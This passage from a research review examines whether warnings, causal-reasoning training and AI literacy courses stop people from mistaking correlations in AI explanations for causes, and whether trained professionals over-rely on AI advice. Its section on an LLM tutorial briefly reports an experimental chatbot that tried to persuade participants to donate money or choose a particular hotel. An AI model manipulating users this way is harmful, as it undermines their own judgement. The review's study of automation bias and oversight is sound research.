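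The note did not fully return people's judgments to what they would have been without any AI. In this experiment, unlike the first, a prediction alone made people more willing to recommend acting on the factors, and the note did not significantly change the recommendations of people who saw only a prediction (p = .39). Tešić and Hahn report in their appendix that people who saw both explanations and the note were still more willing to recommend action than either group that had heard nothing about AI. Some of the remaining difference may be reasonable, because a correlation is weak evidence of a cause. But a manager shouldn't assume that operators who have read a warning will judge causes as if they had never seen the system's output.

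### Good advice may suffer too

The note was the same for every factor, so it gave people no way to tell a degree, which may well raise Tom's salary, from a penthouse, which almost certainly won't. If it only made them more cautious, it could have lowered justified recommendations along with unjustified ones.

The published charts suggest that the note lowered recommendations for almost all the factors. Tešić and Hahn's main comparison pools all nine factors, and they do not report a separate test for the degree, so it isn't clear whether the note weakened people's support for it.

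Suppose a participant would rate the degree at 80 and the penthouse at 30 without a note, and the note lowers her average rating by 10 points. Her ratings might become 70 and 20, which would make her more reluctant to recommend anything but no better at telling the two apart. Or they might become 80 and 10, which would be a real improvement. Because the average is 45 in both cases, an experiment could distinguish them by including several factors with well-established effects and scoring the gap between those factors and the others.

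Excessive caution could do harm at work. For example, a model that predicts sepsis may use low blood pressure as a feature, and a doctor may have good evidence from outside the model for treating the low blood pressure. A general warning that the model's features aren't necessarily causes is true, but it isn't a reason for her to withhold that treatment.

### From Tom to an operator's desk

A recommendation is an imperfect measure of causal belief. Tešić and Hahn asked participants to assume, where relevant, that Tom had the time and money, so that a lack of either would not affect their answers. But someone who thinks an office plant has a tiny chance of helping might still recommend one because it can't do much harm. The story also said that participants had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, so they could reasonably have taken its explanations as that help. Asking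 participants directly whether a plant would raise Tom's salary would have been a useful addition.

The explanations were also unusually simple. No real model produced them, and each one changed a single factor. Together, they implied that any one of nine changes, including buying a plant, would alone have lifted the prediction above £30,000. With a real system, it is more likely that several features would have to change at once, or that only a few single changes would be large enough. Tešić and Hahn suggest that more complex explanations might influence causal beliefs less, though they would also take longer to read and might satisfy people less. Neither experiment included feature attributions, so the results don't show whether a SHAP chart has the same effect.

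The conditions favoured the note. Participants saw it twice, under a heading that marked it as important, and answered the questions straight away. Some may have lowered their ratings because they guessed the researchers wanted them to. The other groups' notes had no significant effect, which is some evidence against this, but those notes were less specific, and people who hadn't seen an explanation had less to correct. The experiment is good evidence that a clear reminder at the moment of judgement can help, but it can't show that someone who reads the same words in an induction course will remember them a month later.

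### Corrections that offer another explanation

Tešić and Hahn drew on research about correcting misinformation when they designed their note. One study they cite, *Correcting Statistical Misinformation About Scientific Findings in the Media* (Irving, Clark and colleagues, 2022), had 129 people read an invented news story in ten short messages. The fourth message claimed that watching more than three and a half hours of television a day speeds up cognitive decline. For about half the readers, the ninth message corrected this. It said that the lead author of the reported study had found only a correlation, and that cognitive decline might lead people to watch more television or that a third factor such as age might play a role.

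Participants then answered five open questions based on the story, and the researchers counted the causal statements. The correction cut these by about half, from an average of 1.5 among people who had not seen it to 0.78 among people who had. Statements that described the link as a correlation rose from 0.18 to 1.05, which shows that people remembered the correction's content.

These counts are low for five questions because many answers were too ambiguous to classify. Words such as "linked" or "associated" could mean either a cause or a correlation. Anyone who tried to check what operators believe by reading their case notes would face the same ambiguity.

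Several participants recognised that the study had found only a correlation but still believed the link was causal. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better memory of the story rather than a change in belief. Similarly, an operator could pass a quiz about what an explanation means and still act as if it showed causation.

About two thirds of the participants, most of whom had a university degree, could adequately explain the difference between causation and correlation. The correction produced a similar pattern of results among those people alone. People who know the difference evidently still need a reminder, and researchers would have to show that longer teaching of causal reasoning leads people to apply it without one.

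The correction in the television story was more specific than the note about Tom. It combined a refutation with possible alternative explanations, as Xuan and colleagues did with their chatbot. Irving and colleagues deliberately made the correction as strong as they could and compared it only with no correction, so they can't tell which part was responsible for its effect. It would still make sense to write warnings this way where possible. For the pumps, instead of a general note that the model has learned correlations, a warning could explain that technicians inspect worn pumps more often, and that inspected pumps may fail more often for that reason. This would give the manager another explanation to replace the idea that inspections cause failures.

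Such a warning takes more work to write, because someone has to know why the feature is correlated with the outcome. If nobody knows, the warning can suggest possible reasons, as the one about television did, but it should make clear that they are only possibilities. Otherwise it might leave people with a new causal belief that is no better supported than the old one.

The effect may also weaken over time. Irving and colleagues tested people immediately. They cite a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy in which corrections worked better when researchers measured beliefs immediately than when they waited at least a day.

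### When the warning is always there

Showing a warning with every prediction would keep people from forgetting it, but they may stop reading it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) examined general disclaimers on information about AI, finance and medicine. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence almost equally in all three areas, at 3.24, 3.27 and 3.23. For AI, a banner at the top of the page was rated 3.11, and the version with no disclaimer was rated 3.12. According to the paper, this suggests that people treat familiar banners as background text.

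Some people even took a disclaimer as a good sign. One participant said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. A bank that puts "correlation is not causation" under every chart might therefore make its loan officers trust the charts more.

This evidence is weaker than that from the salary experiments because it consists of participants' comments and their ratings of trust and influence, with no measure of causal belief. The disclaimers were also general, whereas the note about Tom addressed the specific inference that people were about to make. The difference between the two results is consistent with a warning working better when it is specific and comes just before the judgement. An organisation could test this by showing some operators the warning only when they are about to choose an action, showing it to others on every screen,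 and comparing the two groups' choices.

### Employment counsellors who saw SHAP

Professionals also have causal beliefs that can conflict with an explanation, though they may be less likely than the public to believe that an office plant raises pay. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied this conflict in a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors have to judge whether each newly registered person is likely to remain unemployed for a year or more.

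The researchers gave 156 counsellors at six job centres a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. At three of the centres, chosen at random, counsellors also saw six features selected using SHAP. They could keep the model's rating or replace it with their own. The researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

Education was the feature that stood out. The model tended to give college-educated people a higher risk, while counsellors seemed to believe that education lowers it. Wan and colleagues inferred this belief from the centres without SHAP, where counsellors were more likely to lower the ratings of college-educated people.

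When the model gave a high risk rating and college education was not among the displayed features, counsellors who saw SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less likely to reach a correct final rating than those who didn't. When college education was displayed, the gap grew by another 10.4 points, and most of that increase came from cases in which counsellors changed the model's rating. Seeing college education on the list also made counsellors more confident when they kept the rating and less confident when they changed it.

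Wan and colleagues call the mechanism "causal overattribution", meaning that the display drew attention to the conflicting feature and away from others that mattered. However, they measured the accuracy of decisions and did not ask counsellors what they believed about causes. A counsellor could have rejected the rating because she thought graduates find work more quickly, which is a belief about a correlation. The trial covered only six job centres, so differences between them may also have affected the results. It ran from October 2019 to June 2020, which included the first months of the pandemic, when past experience was an unusually poor guide to the job market.

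If a causal misreading was involved, it did a different kind of harm from the one in Tom's case. A counsellor might think "a degree can't cause unemployment" and reject a correct prediction, but nobody would have advised a jobseeker to give up her degree. A degree may help a person find work, while graduates who register as unemployed may still be at higher risk, for example because those who find jobs quickly never register.

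All the counsellors had attended an information session about the system, where they could ask questions. Wan and colleagues recommend also telling counsellors how the model was trained and why a feature such as college education might correlate with higher risk, but they did not test whether this helps.

A bare warning about correlation could have made things worse here. A counsellor who already doubted the rating might have read "only a correlation" as permission to ignore it, even though a prediction needs only a reliable correlation. The note about Tom did not noticeably weaken people's belief that the factors predict salary, but those people never had to use a prediction that contradicted their own experience. The counsellors would need a warning that the feature may not cause unemployment but can still be a good reason to expect it.

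## Can people be taught to tell correlation from causation?

Operators who could think of other explanations for a correlation without help would depend less on specific, well-timed warnings. Psychologists and education researchers have tried to teach this skill, but their experiments used news stories, imaginary drugs and everyday decisions rather than AI explanations.

Before training, most people are poor at telling correlation from causation. When Bleske-Rechek and colleagues asked people in restaurants to judge short research reports, 63 percent drew causal conclusions from survey data, just as often as from experiments.

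### Drawing the alternatives

In a classroom study at a large university in the US Midwest, third- and fourth-year psychology students spent ten minutes on a worksheet about a real case of mistaking correlation for causation. An education study had reported that 84 percent of people in the best-paid jobs had taken a second algebra course at school. Because of this finding, twenty states required the course for high school graduation, although the study's lead author called the causal relationship "very, very weak".

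Students first wrote whether they found the evidence convincing and thought the states' decision was a good one. They then considered what would have happened without the course, how algebra could lead to a better job, whether people who chose the course differed from those who didn't, and what else could explain both why people took algebra and what they earned. Finally, they compared diagrams with arrows for a direct cause, a reverse cause and a third variable. At the start, 63 percent called the states' decision a good one. By the end, more than three quarters accepted a diagram in which a third variable, such as better schools, explained the link.

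The researchers tested the students a week before the worksheet, right after it and a week later, with new material each time. Students criticised and rated a short news story about a correlational study. They also drew the causal relationships that might explain a headline such as "Smiling increases longevity".

| Measure | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of causal criticisms, out of four types | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
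| Average number of causal relationships drawn, out of four types | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Students who rated the study as supporting its causal claim | 48% | About the same | 37% |

The first two measures, which show how well students could reason about the evidence, improved immediately and stayed higher. The last measure, which is the closest to causal belief, didn't improve until a week later. Some students listed good objections to a causal claim and still rated it as well supported. The researchers suspect these students thought they were being asked whether the data fitted the claim, and the data did fit.

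The study had no control group, because every student did the worksheet. The students were also taking a course in research methods and might have improved anyway, although the course hadn't yet covered the difference between correlational studies and experiments. Only 97 of the 240 students on the course completed all three sessions. And since every news story was about a correlation, a student who had become suspicious of all research would have scored as well as one who had learned to spot the error.

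### One finding, four explanations

One of the news stories claimed that controlling mothers cause their children to overeat. The possible explanations in this table are invented, but all of them fit the finding.

| Type of explanation | What might be happening | Would the child eat less if the mother became less controlling? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Strict rules about food make the child eat more when nobody is looking | Yes |
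| Reverse cause | The child already overeats, and the mother responds with strict rules | No |
| Common cause | Stress at home makes the mother stricter and the child hungrier | No, if the stress continues |
| Chance | The strict mothers in this sample happened to have children who overeat | No |

The last column, which the students' exercise did not include, matters because some alternative explanations still support the original advice. One student suggested that controlling mothers might keep their children studying all day, so that the children got too little exercise and put on fat. The researchers gave credit for drawing such chains, but the mother's behaviour is still the cause in this one, so relaxing her rules would still help. A trainer should therefore ask how many alternatives people can name and whether the proposed action would work under each one.

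Correlations can also arise by chance, which the researchers did not count among their four types of relationship. Chance is important when developers search through many possible features. The developers of the Douglas County risk score started with 460 predictors. If none of them were related to a child's removal from home, about 23 would still pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance. Developers can catch most such flukes by testing a model on new cases. A confounder is harder to catch because the correlation it produces is real and will usually turn up in the new cases too.

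### Training against causal illusions

Randomised experiments provide better evidence, but about a narrower skill. A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. People easily come to believe in a useless remedy if most patients recover anyway, because they notice the recoveries that follow treatment and pay less attention to the ones that happen without it. They should look at the difference between the two recovery rates:

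Δ*P* = *P*(recovery | treatment) − *P*(recovery | no treatment)

*Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes a workshop of about 80 minutes for 62 teenagers at a summer camp. The instructors first tricked the teenagers by attaching a piece of ordinary ferrite to each one's wrist and saying that it improved physical and mental abilities. The teenagers solved mazes only while wearing the ferrite, so they had no results without it for comparison. They then did physical exercises, always first without the ferrite and then with it, so any improvement could have come from practice. Afterwards the instructors explained what was wrong with these tests. They also taught the teenagers to compare like with like, using the example of a fertiliser trial that compares a farm in a rainy place with one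 in a dry place.

For the assessment, each teenager played a doctor with 40 imaginary patients, decided whether to give each one a drug, and saw who recovered. Patients had a 75 percent chance of recovery with or without the drug, so Δ*P* was zero. Half the teenagers did this after the workshop, and the other half, the control group, did it before. On a scale from 0 to 100, the control group rated the useless drug's effectiveness at 62 on average, and the trained group at 31. A second drug raised the chance of recovery from 12.5 to 75 percent, and both groups gave it similar ratings, 70 and 72. The workshop had made the teenagers more accurate about the useless drug without making them doubt the one that worked.

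Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, repeated the training with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite. About 90 percent of the pupils who tried the ring first said that it worked at least a little. After the training, these pupils believed less strongly that the useless drug worked than pupils who had attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel instead, by about half a standard deviation. The two groups' ratings of the effective drug did not differ significantly.

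Six months later, 353 pupils did a similar task about whether an injection made evil aliens harmless. About half of the original effect remained, even though the story was completely different. This time the control pupils came from other classes at the same schools, so the comparison is a little less secure. The result is still unusually good evidence that a single lesson can have an effect months later.

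Training helped partly by changing which cases people chose to look at. In the summer camp experiment, the control group gave the useless drug to 75 percent of the patients and the trained group to only 56 percent, so the trained group saw more people recover without it. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (Barberia, Tubau and colleagues, 2018) tested a different lesson on 106 undergraduates. The lesson taught students to look for evidence against their own ideas and didn't cover how to identify causes. It weakened the causal illusion, but the difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often each student had given the drug.

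Operators can seldom test a cause by experiment. A nurse, for example, can't withhold a treatment from half her patients to see what happens. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that similar training also works when people watch cases without choosing who gets the drug, which is closer to an operator's position.

A more serious limitation is that the useless drug had no correlation with recovery, whereas the features in an AI explanation usually do correlate with the outcome. At the pump plant where inspections had no effect on failure, Δ*P* was still 15 percentage points. A manager who had learned only to compare the two rates would conclude that inspections cause failures. The fertiliser example teaches the necessary next step, which is to check whether the two groups were alike to begin with, but the drug task didn't test whether the pupils had learned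 to do this.

### Does the training carry over to other problems?

Psychologists long doubted that people could learn a general way of reasoning in one subject and use it in another. In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike found, for example, that practice at estimating the areas of rectangles did little to help people estimate the areas of rectangles of a different size and shape. Richard Nisbett and his colleagues argued that this view was too pessimistic, because people already use rough versions of some general rules in daily life and teaching can improve those rules.

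The law of large numbers implies that a large sample is a better guide to a population than a small one. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) found that short training on this rule made people use statistical reasoning more often and use it better. In later work, Nisbett and colleagues reported that training on one subject helped just as much with quite different ones.

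Confounding is closer to what operators need to understand. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) compared first-year and third-year graduate students in four subjects at the University of Michigan, and retested the first-years at the start of their third year. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about statistics and confounded variables in everyday situations. Training in chemistry had no effect on any kind of reasoning tested.

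Lehman and colleagues attribute this to what each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors study causes that produce their effects only some of the time, so they must learn about control groups and biased samples, while chemists can mostly do without them. People choose their own subject, so other differences between the groups could have contributed, but the second test followed the same people over time, which makes it harder to explain the improvement by who enrolled. The results suggest that a doctor may need less teaching about confounders than a loan officer does. They also reflect two years of graduate study, which no employer can reproduce in an induction course.

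How people are taught also seems to matter. Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that a whole course in logic didn't help people check whether cards obeyed an "if–then" rule, but a short lesson on obligations did, because it connected the same logic to a kind of rule people use every day. A practical question such as "Which pumps do we inspect, and why?" may therefore be more useful to the plant manager than a definition of a confounder.

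Martínez and colleagues read the research less favourably and write that statistical training often fails to carry over to new problems unless it is extensive. The 2018 lesson for undergraduates gives some support to this view. Students also answered eight groups of questions about paranormal beliefs, and the lesson changed their answers only in the group about predicting the future, which included astrology. The instructor had used horoscopes as an example. People can apparently apply a lesson to an imaginary drug and still not apply it to beliefs they already hold. Training operators with examples from their own work would be safer than counting on transfer from examples about ice cream or algebra.

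### When caution goes too far

Some students who are taught that correlation does not equal causation wrongly conclude that a correlation rules causation out. Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025), in *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology*, included an exam question about a study that had found a correlation between mood and social media use. Of the 123 students who answered, 63 percent correctly chose that there could be a causal relationship in either direction, 31 percent chose that none was possible in either direction, and only 6 percent concluded that one caused the other. At least 23 percent of students in each of the five classes ruled out causation, and in one class 46 percent did.

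An ordinary exam would miss this problem, because a student who thinks that a correlation rules out a cause will correctly reject every causal claim based on a correlation. Stevens and colleagues suggest that the slogan contributes to the problem. In logic, "correlation does not imply causation" means that a correlation doesn't guarantee a cause. But in everyday English "imply" means "suggest", so the slogan can sound like a reason to dismiss the possibility. The usual examples may make this worse, because they involve things that nobody thinks cause each other, such as ice cream sales and shark attacks, which both rise in hot weather.

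Stevens and colleagues propose that teachers give both errors equal attention, include examples in which correlated things really are cause and effect, and test for both mistakes. Their proposal is sensible, but the exam results show only that the problem exists, and they come from one question at one small college. They leave it to other teachers to develop and test better methods.

The mistake could do harm at work. At the second pump plant, where careless inspections did damage the pumps, a manager who had learned that correlations never reflect causes would not investigate the inspections and would lose 15 pumps a year that he could have saved. The drug experiments are reassuring because trained pupils still recognised the drug that worked. But that drug raised the chance of recovery sixfold, and the pupils might have missed a weaker effect.

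### Does a causal diagram help people decide?

Knowing that a correlation may mislead doesn't tell an operator what to do, and in several experiments, showing people a diagram of the real causes made their decisions worse. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,718 people in the United States what a new student should do to avoid gaining weight. The researchers counted a healthy diet as the right answer because it was the most direct cause among the options they offered. Without any help, 88.8 percent of people chose it, compared with 82.7 percent of those who read a short text about the causes of weight gain and 80.1 percent of those who saw the same information as a diagram.

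Whether a diagram helped seemed to depend on people's familiarity with the topic. On a question about controlling type 2 diabetes, a diagram raised the share of right answers from 69.9 to 86.6 percent among people without the condition. Among the 23 participants with it, the share fell from 61.5 to 50 percent, but the group was too small to show a reliable difference. In a third experiment, the diagram again helped people without diabetes and again worsened answers about weight. It also made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes.

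In the fourth experiment, however, causal information lowered the share of right answers about retirement savings from 70.3 to 58 percent, whether or not people had experience managing a retirement plan. On a new diabetes question, the diagram's benefit for people without the condition was too small to be statistically significant. Participants could evidently read the diagrams, since they had little trouble with causal information about imaginary robots and aliens.

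Zheng and colleagues suspect that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. Experienced participants spent about as long on the questions as the others, which suggests that they didn't ignore the diagram. But the researchers didn't observe how anyone reached a decision, and the participants were members of the public. A nurse's knowledge of sepsis is more extensive and more accurate than most people's knowledge of dieting. That knowledge might help her use a diagram, or it might give her more to reconcile with the diagram.

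Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, found that small diagrams can help people make decisions even about familiar topics. They drew a complex diagram of the causes of body weight and cut it down to the few arrows that mattered for each decision. People chose the right answer 84 percent of the time with the small diagrams and 68 percent with either the full diagram or none. The small diagrams also helped across twelve other topics, including buying a house and saving for retirement. For these topics, highlighting the relevant arrows in the full diagram worked about as well. Adding even a little information beyond what the decision required made people's choices worse.

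These gains come partly from the method, because the small diagrams showed only the causes behind the right answer and so nearly gave it away. Whoever cuts down a diagram also influences the decision. In one question, Daniel wanted to lose weight, and his options included adding vegetables to his recipes and fast-forwarding through television commercials. Without a diagram, 96 percent of people recommended the vegetables and 1 percent the fast-forwarding. With a small diagram in which food advertising affected diet and diet affected weight, 55 percent recommended the vegetables and 44 percent the fast-forwarding. Both options act on causes in the diagram, but changing his diet is more direct.

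These experiments show that replacing a chart of correlations with a chart of causes isn't enough, and that the new chart has to fit the decision. They don't show whether people would mistake an AI system's correlations for causes, because they all measured the accuracy of decisions and used diagrams of causes that the researchers took from published guidance.

### An operator with little time

None of this training will help a busy operator unless she notices that it applies. Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006) distinguish quick judgements, which need only a suitable cue, from judgements based on a learned rule. To use a rule, people have to recognise that the situation calls for it and have enough mental capacity and motivation. Being asked to criticise a study helped the psychology students on all three counts. Nobody has asked the operator to criticise the bar labelled "risk" on her screen,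 and it doesn't look like a study.

An operator also has to know enough about how the data arose to think of a realistic alternative explanation. The students could draw on their own years at school when they thought about algebra and pay. A doctor would have to know that the pneumonia records covered only patients in hospital, and practice with causal diagrams would not teach her that.

Students had ten minutes for the worksheet and fifteen for each set of test questions, while a screening team in Colorado has five to ten minutes for a whole case. Working out alternative explanations beforehand for the most common features would help, because the team would then only have to remember them. A screener who has already learned why missing birth dates can lower a child's risk score may recognise the problem in seconds, while one who has to work it out during the meeting probably won't finish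 before the team moves on to the next child.

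## Does general teaching about AI, or practice with a system, improve decisions?

A course on how AI works is easier to set up than lessons on one model's features, and everyone in an organisation can take the same one. But knowing about AI, understanding an explanation and making accurate decisions are different things. A loan officer could learn that models find patterns in past records and still misread a SHAP chart, or read the chart correctly and still approve the wrong loans. Researchers test knowledge of AI with quizzes and self-ratings, understanding with questions about a display, and decisions with cases that have a right answer. Measuring causal beliefs requires separate questions, which the main experiments on AI courses and practice did not include.

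### When more reliance looks like better judgement

Decision quality is hard to measure. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies count how often people switch to the AI's answer, and others measure how far they move towards it on a scale. Neither method measures whether people were right to change their answers. Appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overruling wrong advice, is a better measure, but it can rise without any improvement in judgement.

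Suppose an AI is right in 75 percent of cases, and an operator follows it at the same rate *a* whether it is right or wrong. Her rate of appropriate reliance is

0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) = 0.25 + 0.5*a*

If she follows the AI 70 percent of the time, she scores 60 percent. If she follows it 80 percent of the time, she scores 65 percent, although she is no better at spotting its errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI of that accuracy, found something similar. People who saw only the AI's overall advice relied on it appropriately in 61.8 percent of cases. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data raised this to 66.9 percent, but only because people followed the AI more often. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. Trainers should therefore record reliance separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The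 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance, and differences in scoring may be part of the reason.

### Mushrooms

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, with help from an app that classified pictures. The researchers separately varied whether people saw explanations, which combined feature attributions with example pictures, and whether they received a lesson on how the AI worked.

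People who saw explanations made better decisions and trusted the app more appropriately. The lesson had no detectable effect on performance, which surprised the researchers. People who already knew more about AI or about mushrooms didn't do better either.

One plausible reason is that the lesson was about the AI in general, while each decision was about one mushroom, which an explanation can provide evidence about. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* by Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), a second experiment with 501 people, fits this account. Pictures of similar mushrooms improved decisions the most, probably because people could compare them with the one they were judging. Explanations seemed to help most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model, may be less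 useful than designers expect.

Both experiments measured the accuracy of decisions, and mistaking a correlation for a cause would not have made decisions in this task less accurate. A mushroom picker needs to know whether a mushroom is poisonous, not how to make it edible. The kind of explanation that helps with that decision could still mislead a nurse who has to choose a treatment.

### HR managers who knew more about AI

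If a lesson makes little difference, people may need to know much more about AI before they can use an explanation. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) compared 410 human resources managers in Germany who had different levels of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to understand and assess AI systems. The managers rated their own literacy, for example by saying how well they could explain the way AI applications make decisions.

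Each manager first saw a dashboard that ranked job applicants without explaining the ranking, then a version that added either a list of important features, a counterfactual explanation, or a summary of the model's ranking criteria. For each dashboard, they answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Guessing would give about 1.7 correct answers out of five.

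| Addition to the dashboard | Low literacy: before → after | Medium literacy: before → after | High literacy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual explanation | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

*Statistically significant change.

Only one group understood significantly more with an explanation, and its starting score of 1.98 was unusually low. The other two groups with high literacy scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. If this group had started at about 2.4, it would have gained about 1 point instead of 1.4. But its final score was the highest in the study, so the feature list may well have helped, though by less than the measured 1.4 points.

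The summary of ranking criteria lowered understanding at every level of literacy, yet managers rated the dashboard more highly with it than without it.

Managers who rated their literacy as high also did worse on the plain dashboards than those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence, which is another reason not to judge a course by how people rate their own literacy.

The study can't show what a course would do, because nobody received training. People with high and low literacy may also differ in other ways, such as age or the kind of work they do. The researchers measured understanding of the dashboard, but not hiring decisions or causal beliefs. For instance, they did not ask whether a rejected applicant would become a better employee by acquiring a skill on the list.

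### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested teaching in *Train Yourself as an LLM* by randomly assigning 274 people in the United States to either an interactive tutorial or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, people took the role of a language model in training. They predicted the next piece of a text, imitated sample answers, and chose the better of two acceptable responses, while an on-screen score showed how well they were learning.

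Afterwards, people rated their own AI literacy on a scale with a maximum of 70. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 and the video group 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Everyone then interacted with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without a good cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 percent lower in the tutorial group. For example, if it had persuaded 40 percent of the video group, it would have persuaded about 28 percent of the tutorial group. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak (p = .045), and the true reduction in odds could be from 4 to 65 percent.

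This is still more encouraging than the mushroom lesson, because the teaching changed what people did. However, the tutorial included material on persuasion, such as examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, and people may have used that instead of their new knowledge of how a model learns. Resisting persuasion also isn't the same as deciding well, since giving money to a charity need not be a mistake. The study did not test whether people could interpret an explanation or recognise an unsupported causal claim.

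### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Professionals can take much longer courses, but these don't remove automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically.

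The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three patients. Other physicians scored the reasoning and next steps in each answer without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 percent with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

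That average includes the three patients whose recommendations were sound. If the errors did no harm in those cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater among those who did. The researchers planted the errors, so a better model would not have changed the result, although it would make such errors rarer in practice.

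The trial shows that trained physicians are vulnerable. Every participant had taken the course, so there is no untrained group to show whether it protected them at all.

An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. It assigned 60 trained physicians to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4 percent and the others 42.6 percent. Both groups had the training, so the gain came from access to the model, although the paper presents it as support for AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they apparently didn't use some of its good advice. Trained physicians can therefore follow an AI too much in one setting and too little in another.

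Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried helping physicians during the decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

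This study tested the cues, because both groups had the training. The cues showed physicians which cases to check, which a general course can't do. But a physician who relies on the traffic light is relying on another automated aid, which could show green when all the models make the same mistake.

In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher after an AI course, when they could also use AI, than they had before. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. A comparison group that used AI without the course seemed impractical, because few physicians would repeat long tests without the course as an incentive. Researchers could get around this by promising everyone the course but testing half of them, with AI, before they take it. The ferrite workshop for teenagers had a control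 group of this kind.

### Experience and warnings

Knowledge of the subject protects people somewhat better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Experts have more knowledge to check a suggestion against, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

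A hospital could warn its staff that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such a warning in three experiments with a made-up disease. People classified tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, first with help from an AI that consistently got one kind of sample wrong, and then without the AI.

People told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time were less likely to follow its wrong suggestions than people told it was right 80 percent of the time. They were also less likely to repeat its mistakes once they no longer had it. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes. But in the third experiment, even people who had been warned made more errors with the AI than people who worked alone.

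The copying is a problem for on-the-job learning because someone who works with a flawed system without finding out the right answers may gradually adopt its mistakes.

### Meeting failures during training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people about an automated aid's failures with letting them experience those failures in practice. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students first learned to find and fix faults by hand, so they could check the aid.

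The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for one group. For the other, it raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told the students which faults they had detected.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. In the group that had only heard about failures, 80 percent overlooked this fault until the system had reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of the group that had experienced missed alarms in training. Experiencing this failure made the first group almost as good as the second at noticing missed faults. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22 and 18 percent.

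However, the benefit was narrow. The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, a kind of error neither group had met in training, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Practice with missed alarms made no difference here. Most of those who followed the diagnosis had not fully checked it, but about a fifth had looked at all the information that proved it wrong.

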